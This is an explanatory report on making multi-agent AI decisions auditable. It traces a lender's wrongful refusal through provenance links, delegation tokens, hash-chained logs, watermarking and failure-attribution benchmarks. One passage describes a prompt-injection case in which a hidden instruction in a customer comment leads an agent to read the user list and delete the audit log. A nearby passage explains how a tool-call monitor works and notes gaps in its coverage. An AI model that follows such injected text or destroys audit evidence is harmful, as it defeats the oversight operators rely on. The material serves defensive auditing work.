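| Vendor's assessment | used | Document summary, and data the lender cannot see |
| Document summary | was generated by | Reading the documents |
| Reading the documents | used | Tax papers and bank statements |
| Officer's review | used | Refusal letter and orchestrator's summary |

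An auditor traces the refusal by following the graph's arrows from the letter. The letter's two grounds, insufficient income and unverified information, lead to two different assessors, but both paths then meet at the document summary, which lists "annual income: 27,000". The next arrows lead to the tax papers, where the 27,000 covers nine months. The graph narrows the search to one step, but the auditor still has to compare the summary with the tax papers to find the mistake.

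A missing arrow can also be informative. The officer's review has no direct arrow to the tax papers, only a path through the agents' summaries and findings, so if the record is complete, the officer never opened the papers.

Once the lender finds the mistake, it can follow the arrows in the other direction to see what else the false figure reached. Both findings and the letter need to be redone. The vendor's rating may also be wrong, but the graph cannot be used to tell, because "used" means only that the vendor's agent received the summary, not that it relied on the income figure.

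### Which links existing systems record

Wang and colleagues extend PROV to nine types of link and ask how anyone could establish each one.

| Link | Question it answers | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate | What did the software give this step, and what did the step produce? | From ordinary logs |
| Trigger | Did this event cause the step to happen at all? | From logs if software starts the step automatically, otherwise by inference |
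| Update | Which version replaced which? | From logs if the storage numbers its versions, otherwise by inference |
| Derive | Did this text come from that one? | By comparing them, or from the agent's own account |
| Depend on | Would the step have gone differently without this input? | By rerunning the step without the input or with a different one, or by tracking how information flows |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Does the evidence justify a claim, conflict with it, or make it unusable? | By a person's or model's judgement, or from the agent's own account |

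The lender's mistake shows why these distinctions matter. The document summary was *derived* from the tax papers, but the papers did not *support* it, because they never gave an annual income. A system that records only where a figure came from would make this false statement look well sourced. The fraud finding *depended on* the summary even though the summary had no good evidence behind it.

The reliability of a link depends on how it was established. Links that an agent declares about its own work, such as citations, are the least reliable, because the agent can cite a page it did not use or one that does not support the claim. A graph that mixes logged, inferred and declared links should therefore label each link with its type.

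More detailed logging does not help with the harder links, because even a record of every word an agent read and wrote would not show which words changed its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to log whole steps and spend the rest of the budget on making those steps rerunnable and on reviewers who judge support by a fixed standard. The lender already stores each agent's input context, so it has some of what it needs for a rerun.

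None of the systems in the survey explains how evidence, tools, memory, messages and actions together shaped a result. Programs that check citations usually compare a final answer with its sources and ignore what agents told one another. Security programs trace where the details of a tool call came from, but often don't check whether the evidence justified the call. None of the 25 benchmark entries tests the complete chain, and the survey includes far fewer works on links between agents than on tools or memory. The survey began with 15 well-known works and followed citations from there, so it may have missed some systems.

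Scoring a graph is also difficult because several versions may be defensible. For example, reviewers can disagree about whether a document counts as a dependency if an agent had it but did not need it. Even without an answer key, the lender can check for steps that used a figure after someone had marked it as invalid.

None of the nine types directly links an action to the permission for it, or an outcome to the agent responsible. Wang and colleagues leave both links as possible additions because the works they reviewed express delegation only indirectly.

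### From an action back to a person

A delegation chain traces a task from the person who authorised it, through each agent that passed it on, to the tool that carried it out. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) contrasts this with the methods used against deepfakes, which establish whether an image is authentic but not under whose authority a system acted.

Each agent first needs its own identity. If all six of the lender's agents log in with one shared account, the letter tool's records cannot show which one sent the refusal. If an agent uses the officer's password, the records cannot show whether a person or a program acted. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) call for access systems that distinguish agents from people and link each agent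 to the user it acts for. One standard they are considering, SPIFFE, gives every running program a cryptographic identity that other programs can check.

The agent then needs proof of its authority. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, a program receives a token, a digital pass that sets out what its holder may do. An extension called token exchange lets an agent that hands on a task obtain a new token for the recipient, with narrower permissions. The new token can identify both the person whose authority it carries and the agent using it. If the tool records these details with each call, an auditor can trace the call back to that agent and person.

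For the refusal, the chain runs from the letter tool to the decision writer, then to the orchestrator, then to the head of lending, who approved the system's instructions. That chain explains why the decision writer may send letters, but the officer authorised this particular letter in approval 977. The record should include both, because a standing permission does not show that anyone authorised a specific act. The chain often breaks at this point, when developers give an agent a long-lived password or token that is not tied to any task.

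The link between records also breaks when agents belong to different companies. Srinivasan notes that when an orchestrator picks other firms' agents during a run, the company using the system may not know which agents worked for it. The vendor's agent could pass the credit check to a third company's agent without the lender noticing. The handoff records that Srinivasan proposes would therefore have to name each agent's developer. Otherwise, even a flawless log of actions would not identify anyone who could answer for them.

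The NIST draft asks how to handle such delegation but does not answer. It also asks how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval so that nobody can later deny it. The project it proposes would start with agents inside an organisation, where controls are easier to apply, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

### The state of the shared conventions

Identifiers and tokens can link records only if software from different makers writes them in compatible ways. OpenTelemetry provides common names for the steps of an AI system. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that recent versions added names for tool connections and for workflows with several steps. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release in their new repository on 21 August, so names may change again.

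Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field that identifies a model's supplier, but *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep using their old version by default. Two of the lender's agents could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss entries recorded under the other. The lender should store the version of the conventions with each log and translate old names into new ones.

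The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its release of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) standardized the names of the fields that carry a run's identifier, so a single trace can now follow a call from the agent's application to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls. The same release removed the session identifier that used to group an agent's calls to a server. A tool that needs to connect several calls can instead return a reference, such as a case number, for the model to include in later calls. An auditor can then use the reference to link the calls, if the log keeps the details of each one.

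The tracing proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how to write a run's identifier when software passes one on, but does not require software to pass it on. MCP's July release began phasing out the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months, and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records.

In September 2026, the software engineer Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticised MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is too broad on tracing, since the July release standardises the identifier's format, but MCP still doesn't specify what the records must contain or require anyone to keep them. The release also lets a company decide centrally which agents may connect to which systems, a change Duraphe welcomes, but an auditor still needs a record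 of what each agent did in those systems.

Agents from different companies can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards so that recipients can check who issued them. But A2A covers only the exchange between agents, not what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process, where the lender cannot trace the "borderline" rating.

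NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its aims as supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity. The draft on identity drew more than 600 responses, but the demonstration project was still being planned in November, according to the notice for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft. In the meantime, the lender can use the vendor's contract to require that the vendor's agent accept the run's identifier, return it with every rating, and name any other agent that contributed.

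## Protecting the records and limiting who reads them

Linked records can show how a false income figure reached the refusal letter, but only if nobody has changed them since. After the applicant's complaint, an administrator with access to the lender's database could change the document reader's message from "annual income: 27,000" to "income for nine months: 27,000", and the affordability assessor would appear to have made the mistake. The log also contains the applicant's tax papers, so the lender has to control who can read it as well as who can change it.

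### Four strengths of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels.

| Level | Protection | What a dishonest administrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Edit the message without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only: the storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones | Get around the storage's controls, after which nothing in the entries would reveal the change |
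| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry carries a code that depends on all earlier entries | Edit the message and recalculate every later code |
| 3 | Signed: a digital signature lets outsiders check entries without relying on the lender's system | Remove the newest entries, or sign false ones with a stolen key |

Moving up a level protects records only against later changes. If the lender starts signing its log today, the signatures will reveal any change made to the December refusal from now on, but not one made last week.

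### How a hash chain reveals a change

The digital fingerprint that the lender stores with each letter is a hash. A common way to compute one, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a code of 256 bits, and nobody has found a practical way to produce two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each code also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing them. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses this formula for a log of agents' tool calls, and first writes every entry in a standard format so that identical entries always give identical hashes.

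Suppose the document reader's message is entry 5 and the administrator edits it. An auditor recalculates the chain from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 4: document reader opens the tax papers | 7d21 | 7d21 |
| 5: document reader's message (edited) | c0e8 | 19b4 |
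| 6: orchestrator passes the message on | 52af | e673 |
| 20: decision writer sends the letter | a91c | 3d08 |

The first mismatch is at entry 5, so the auditor knows where the change begins. But an administrator who controls the whole database could replace the stored hashes with the recalculated ones in seconds, and the chain would look intact. Signatures prevent this if the administrator does not have the signing key. The other defence is to have someone else keep a copy of the last hash, a91c.

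### Checking one entry in a million

To check a chain, an auditor has to process every entry between two known hashes, so an inspector interested in one applicant would have to process everyone else's entries too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. At 20,000 entries a month, the lender's refusals would fill a log of 1,048,576 entries in a little over four years. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so the software would reach the top hash after 20 rounds.

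To prove that the document reader's message is in this log, the lender gives the inspector the message and 20 hashes, one for the neighbouring branch at each level. The inspector hashes the message, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this up the tree. If the final result equals the top hash, the log contains exactly this message. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and contain nothing readable about other applicants.

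*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two structures for a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained one randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree. A tree can also give a short proof that a newer log begins with an exact copy of an older one, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) shows how, step by step. The inspector can use this proof to confirm that the lender has only added entries since the last visit.

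### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

These proofs are worthless if the lender can replace the hash that the inspector checks them against. The lender could rewrite the log and calculate a new top hash. It could also delete the newest entries, leaving a shorter chain with every link intact. An auditor who replays the chain can detect that deletion only with a later hash from another source, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it.

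The lender could send its latest hash every hour to an outside auditor or a public timestamping service. If the lender later changed or removed an entry covered by one of those hashes, the log would no longer match that hash. The newest entries would remain unprotected until the next hash went out. In Shaw's system, which signs its log at intervals, up to several hundred entries at a time were still unsigned.

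The outside party also has to compare the hashes with the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a company can tamper, without being caught, with any part of a log that it knows nobody will check. They also want auditors to exchange the hashes they receive, because a dishonest company could show each auditor a different log.

### What an intact log does not prove

Hashes and signatures can show that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that it was true when written, so the false entry "annual income: 27,000" would pass every one of these checks.

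An intact log can also lack entries that the system never saved. Shaw tested for such gaps in a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead. The service saves each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and returns no decision if the save fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and full storage, and compared the log with a separate list of the decisions returned to the requesting program. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, the log contained every returned decision.

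Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. In five runs with crashes, seven decisions disappeared after the service had returned them, but every chain still passed its checks. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the customer would have received the money, and an auditor would have found no record of the permission and no sign that one was missing.

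Because the system saves each decision before sending it, the log can include decisions that the agent received late or not at all. In the 70 runs, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second deadline at which the agent's software would have given up waiting. An auditor can therefore use the log to establish which actions the system allowed, but not which ones took place. The lender still needs the mail service's list to show that a letter went out.

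### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

An agent with access to its own log could damage it even if nobody at the lender intends that. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that summarises customer feedback. An attacker hides an instruction in one comment, and the model responds with a database command that reads the list of users and then deletes the audit log. If the agent's database account allows deletion, the command destroys the evidence of the attack.

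*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes keeping the log, the rules and the signing keys on a separate computer. The agent's tool calls pass through that computer for approval, but the agent has no credentials to read or change what is stored there. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* similarly recommends signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold and storing the signed receipt where the agent cannot access it. The writer is developing a product that does this, and overstates the case by saying that an alterable log has no value as evidence, since an independent record can confirm parts of it. But the separation makes sense with any product. The lender should apply it to its staff too, so that nobody who can edit the log also controls the signing key.

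### What it costs to check and sign each tool call

Aegis, Yuan and colleagues' system, intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It extracts all the text from a call, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and checks it against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. Aegis signs a record of each decision and adds the record to a hash chain, which puts Aegis on the highest of the four levels.

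Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95 per cent of calls taking at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99 per cent at most 23.1. They estimate that a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, twenty tool calls would add about a sixth of a second to a loan decision, too little for an applicant to notice.

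The test does not settle how much delay the checks add in practice. Yuan and colleagues list extracting the text, sending it to the checking software and back, scanning it and applying the rules as part of the measurement. They do not list signing or storing the record, although Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, cite 8.3 milliseconds as the time for checks with tamper-evident records. A chart in the paper gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 16.1. A local test is also weak evidence about delays over a long network connection or with many agents working at once. Calls that wait for a person can take up to five minutes, and calls that an agent makes outside the monitored software are neither checked nor recorded.

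Other measurements suggest that hashing adds little delay, but storing records safely adds a significant amount. In *Governed MCP* (2026), adding a record to a hash chain took 0.73 microseconds per call, less than a ten-thousandth of the delay with Aegis. In Shaw's system, saving each entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision when the load was low. Each entry also has to wait for the one before it, because it needs that entry's hash. On one laptop, a single chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99 per cent of requests answered within half a second.

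At that speed, the lender could save a month's 20,000 entries in about six minutes. A trading firm whose agents make hundreds of calls a second would need faster equipment or several chains. Four chains on Shaw's laptop handled about three times as many decisions as one, but an auditor would have to check four final hashes instead of one.

### Full records and private data

A fuller record also exposes more sensitive information. Every stored input context may contain another copy of the applicant's tax papers. The log also holds the lender's instructions to its agents, perhaps some of the vendor's methods, and a detailed history of what the officer looked at and for how long. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such logs must not be used to justify surveillance of workers or users.

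For personal data, the conflict is also legal. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs, but the lender cannot know in advance which details a later dispute will depend on. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and list possible remedies, but do not establish which remedies still leave a record good enough for an audit.

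Hash chains make the problem harder, because deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain. Corrections are fairly easy to handle. When the applicant has her income corrected, the lender can add a new entry that refers to the old one, which also preserves the evidence that the original figure was wrong. The lender has four main ways to limit what the log reveals.

| Remedy | How the lender could use it | What it costs the auditor |
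|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Replace names and account numbers with placeholders before saving an entry | Nobody can restore the missing details, and the auditor cannot check any rule that depends on them |
| Separate encrypted storage | Keep the tax papers in an encrypted store and only their hash in the log | The auditor needs both the file and its key, and without them the hash shows only that some file existed |
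| Graded access | Let engineers see times and errors, officers see their own cases, and inspectors see everything | The auditor has to wait for permission and may not know what to ask for |
| Timed deletion | Destroy the contents once the legal retention period is over | If a complaint arrives later, the auditor finds the hash but not the evidence |

Redaction carries the greatest risk for an audit because the lender has to choose what to remove before it knows which details the audit will need. Replacing the applicant's name would do no harm, as the application number still identifies her case. But a program that masked every date and amount would remove the nine months and the 27,000 euros, and no one could find the mistake without them.

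Separate storage keeps the evidence intact, but a hash hides a short value less well than a long document. Someone who saw the hash of an income figure could hash every whole number up to a million and look for a match, which takes a computer about a second. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the value before hashing it, and storing that number with the encrypted original.

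Graded access needs its own log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording who exports which evidence and when, so that an auditor can also detect misuse of the records. They propose a related arrangement for companies that will not share their full logs. The vendor could give the lender a signed reference to its record of the "borderline" rating, along with the record's hash and the model version. If the vendor later opened the record to an inspector, the inspector could use the hash to check whether the record had changed. Until then, the lender would know that a record existed but not why the agent chose "borderline".

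Encryption also makes timed deletion easier. If the lender uses a separate key for each application, it can destroy that key on schedule, making every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The hashes stay in the log, so the chain still passes its checks. Crosby and Wallach describe another method for logs stored as trees, in which the software labels each event, deletes old events according to an agreed rule, and can then prove that it deleted nothing else. With either method, the lender must suspend deletion for any application under dispute.

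Encrypted storage with one key per application suits the lender best, because it keeps engineers from reading the tax papers but lets the inspector open a disputed case in full.

### What survives when the logs are gone

If part of the log is missing, an auditor can check other systems' records and backups. But sometimes only the final text is left, for example when someone has copied an agent's answer into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part.

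A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and using the scores to choose one. In a proposed method called Implicit Execution Tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others. The effect on any one word is tiny, but over a longer passage it forms a statistical signature. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the signature did not significantly change the agents' accuracy.

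An auditor needs a list of all the agents' keys. A program moves along the text in windows of 64 tokens and calculates how well each window matches each key. The program marks a boundary between two agents' contributions where the best-matching key changes.

The researchers tested teams of four, five and six agents, arranged as chains, stars and trees, all using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent, compared with 73 to 77 per cent for the best method that used no signature. Two large language models, working from the text alone, identified the right agent for less than a third of the tokens.

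In a second experiment, the researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed runs, then used the signatures to restore as many names as possible. A language model using the restored records correctly identified the agent that had caused the failure in 21.51 to 24.45 per cent of cases, depending on how it went through the record. Without the signatures, it was right in at most 4.17 per cent of cases. This low score is unsurprising because every agent in the stripped records had the same name.

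*Auditable Agents* reports these results as "agent-level attribution", which could wrongly suggest that the signature itself mostly fails when names are missing. The two experiments measured different tasks, and finding the agent at fault is much harder than finding the author of a passage. Even with all names intact, the model identified the agent at fault in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases. Still, more than three in four answers from the restored records were wrong, far too many for anyone to assign responsibility on that basis.

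The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Every agent must add its signature honestly, and the operator must be able to adjust the model's scores, which an outside supplier may not allow. Replacing personal details with placeholders barely weakened the signature, but translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unsigned text. The researchers did not test attackers who try to remove or forge a signature.

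The lender would get more from a second, encrypted copy of every agent's input context than from signatures. Neither the agents nor the administrators of the main log should be able to change this copy. Even a perfect signature would not have explained the lender's refusal, because it would have identified the decision writer, which wrote the whole letter, and not the document reader, which made the mistake. The vendor's one-word rating, "borderline", is too short to carry a signature. An auditor also could not recover the tax papers, the tool calls or the officer's approval from the letter.

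## Finding which agent caused a failure

Once every agent's input context is safely stored, the lender can trace the wrongful refusal to the step that caused it. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. People can do this by hand, but slowly. In 2025, three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. Researchers have therefore tried using language models instead, with results that depend partly on how the cause is defined.

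### Two definitions of the decisive error

The 184 runs come from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built to test such models. They define a decisive error by imagining a correction. Take a failed run, replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if

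Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

where τ is the original run and τ′ is the run with that one step corrected. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

For the lender, this is the document reader's summary. The failed attempt to open the applicant's papers came earlier but did no harm.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant. It looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes unavoidable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it two steps later, so the paper attributes the failure to the verifier.

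The lender employs an officer to catch wrong refusals, so this definition points to the officer's approval, assuming the officer had a real chance to notice the mistake. But the screen did not show the tax papers, so one could also argue that failure was already unavoidable once the orchestrator sent the officer a summary without them.

Both answers are useful, because the lender can use one to fix how the document reader labels income and the other to fix the review. But a tool that is right under one definition can be wrong under the other, and researchers have not settled on either. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, found that researchers use "attribution" for different tasks: finding the responsible agent and step, the type of error, a faulty interaction or a fault in the workflow.

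### Five ways to search a trace

The simplest procedure is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which agent and step caused the failure. The model can relate the steps to each other, but it can easily miss one wrong label in a long trace.

A model can also read the trace one step at a time and stop at the first step it considers a mistake. Each step gets more attention, but the model has to judge it before seeing its consequences, and the search ends early if the model wrongly flags a correct step.

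Searching by halves means asking which half of the trace contains the mistake, discarding the other half, and repeating. Searching the lender's 20 steps this way would take about five questions. But one wrong answer permanently discards the half that contains the mistake. That could happen in the lender's run, where the visible trouble, such as the suspicion of fraud, came well after the misread income.

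Chen and colleagues also let an agent navigate the trace, with tools to list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. At the lender, such an agent could work back from the letter to the document reader's step and compare the reader's summary with the tax papers in its input context.

The fifth procedure is to rerun the system from a suspected step with one thing changed. It is the only procedure that tests the suspicion rather than relying on reasoning.

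### Who&When and TraceElephant

Who&When contains failures from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and developers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Zhang and colleagues tested the first three procedures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Reading the whole trace identified the right agent most often, in 53.5 per cent of cases. Going step by step was the best way to find the right step, but it succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. On Magentic-One's longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to almost zero.

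These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they prompted a useful objection. Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this leaves developers unable to reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures.

TraceElephant stores each agent's full input context, the team's instructions, tools and code, and a copy of the system that researchers can rerun. It contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and TraceElephant counts its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. Three experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what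 chance would produce. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the labels treated as correct are partly negotiated, especially for the step.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o. For the first two columns, the model also received the correct answer to the team's task, or the results of software tests.

| Procedure | Agent | Step | Step, without the correct answer |
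|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Search by halves | 38.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| Agent navigates the trace | 65.9 | 30.3 | 26.1 |
| Agent navigates, then re-runs | 66.7 | 33.3 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and had the navigating agent try again. "Metadata" here means the description of the system, including its code and its agents' instructions.

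| What the record contained | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the top and bottom rows as a 76 per cent improvement in finding the step. This is a relative increase, from 17 to 30 correct answers in a hundred, but it is still the best argument for storing input contexts.

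Early mistakes, such as the lender's, were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator, as the lender's system does. The navigating agent identified 8 per cent of decisive steps in the first third of a run, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes often show no effect until much later, whereas late ones leave clear contradictions nearby.

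### Running the refusal again

A trace can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone making this causal claim should support it by rerunning the system with only the suspected cause changed.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one way to do this. Software restarts the system and checks each call against the record. If the call matches, the software returns the recorded result. If it does not, the replay stops. At the chosen step, the software makes the change, and the agents and tools run live from then on.

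The lender could test the document summary like this:

1. Copy the system into a test environment where the letter tool sends nothing.
2. Replay the run up to the document reader's summary.
3. Replace "annual income: 27,000" with "income for nine months: 27,000" and leave everything else alone.
4. Let the assessors, the orchestrator and the decision writer run live, and note whether the draft letter approves the loan.
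5. Repeat the test several times, and then do the same with the original summary.

With the corrected summary, the loan should pass both the affordability check and the fraud check. The vendor's agent has to run live too, because it also received the wrong summary. The test ends at the draft letter because the officer already knows the case and so cannot review it afresh.

Suppose nine of ten runs with the corrected summary end in approval, compared with one of ten with the original. This 80-percentage-point difference is strong evidence that the summary caused the refusal. If eight of the ten runs with the original summary had also ended in approval, the refusal would have been largely bad luck, and the error in the summary would explain little of it.

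*MASIF* (2026) compared repaired and unchanged re-runs in seven combinations of system and task. In four of them, repairs rescued many more failed runs than re-running without changes. In one combination, on mathematics problems, 42.1 per cent of the failed runs succeeded when re-run unchanged, and the repairs brought no clear further benefit. An investigator without the unchanged re-runs would have credited the repairs with those successes.

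*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores models by this kind of comparison instead of by agreement with experts. It uses 62 failures by single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A model read each failed run and chose one action to replace. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When the agent continued from a randomly chosen step with its own action unchanged, it succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

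Changing a step near the one that caused a failure can make the agent less likely to succeed. In one run, nine models each rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts with each rewrite. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

Canale and Soulis also found that GPT-6 Astra, the model that most often chose the step the others favoured, came eighth at repairing runs. A run can be repaired at a later step than the one where the trouble began, so a successful re-run doesn't establish the earliest cause either. At the lender, correcting only the affordability finding might also have produced an approval, because one refusal out of three might not have been enough to prevent it. To find the earliest cause, the lender would have to test the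 earlier steps too.

Re-runs can also mislead if the restored system differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system in which tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five re-runs from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The lender should therefore compare an unchanged re-run with the original run as well as with other re-runs. Models hosted by outside companies may never produce exactly the same output twice, in which case the lender has to compare how often each result occurs over many runs.

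The change must also cover everything the mistake affected. If the document reader had saved the false income in a customer database, correcting only its message would leave the assessors with two conflicting figures.

TraceElephant's re-runs are a weaker test than the one described here. They change the input to a suspected step but cover only the next three steps, because chance differences accumulate over longer runs. At the lender, such a re-run might show that the assessors had changed their findings, but not that the applicant would have got the loan.

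### The best results of autumn 2026

Newer methods try to separate the origin of an error from its symptoms. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces back from where the failure becomes visible through the steps that supplied its information. A model then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or altered it, and where someone corrected it. A separate search looks for agents that repeat themselves without making progress. Together, the searches produce up to four suspects, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. An auditor would trace a failure back through the lender's provenance graph in the same way.

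*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) also builds a graph of dependencies. It links two steps only if the earlier one seems both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then estimates how much closer correcting each nearby step would bring the result to the right answer. In both methods, a language model predicts the effect of a correction without anyone rerunning the system.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduces what the model has to read. Its software selects steps linked by handoffs or by a shared distinctive figure or phrase, and replaces repeated passages with references. The model then needs only one call to name the agent that caused the failure.

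All three used Who&When. The table shows each work's best percentage across the models it tested. It includes *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models.

| Work | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, error propagation | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
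| Wang and colleagues, dependency graph | – | 24.1 | – | 53.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, selected steps | 65.5 | 32.8 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain questions | 82.1 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 52.4 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Liao and colleagues withheld the correct answer to the task and got their best results with the old GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues supplied the answer. The scores of Zheng and colleagues are multiples of 1/28 and 1/63, which suggests that they tested about half of the failures. If so, a single Magentic-One run would change their score by 3.6 points. When Luo and colleagues tested the dependency graph themselves, with other models, it found at most 43.7 per cent of the steps in the generated teams, rather than 53.2 per cent. Still, newer models have clearly improved results, and asking them directly now works about as well as an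 elaborate method did with an older model.

Most of the high scores come from the generated teams, whose traces average fewer than nine steps. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 traces that average 156 steps, without supplying the correct answers. It named the right agent in 52.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 23.6 per cent, and came within five steps of it in 36.2 per cent. Both step scores were the best among the nine methods they compared, and the method used less than half as many tokens as reading the whole trace.

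Guessing by position also scores well on some benchmarks. Canale and Soulis cite an audit by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined 143 real traces in which the mistakes did not cluster at the end. On these traces, GPT-4o never named the exact step and came within two steps in 18 per cent of cases. Difficulty depends on the number of agents as well as the length of the trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, because attribution on them is already nearly perfect.

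### When there is no single culprit

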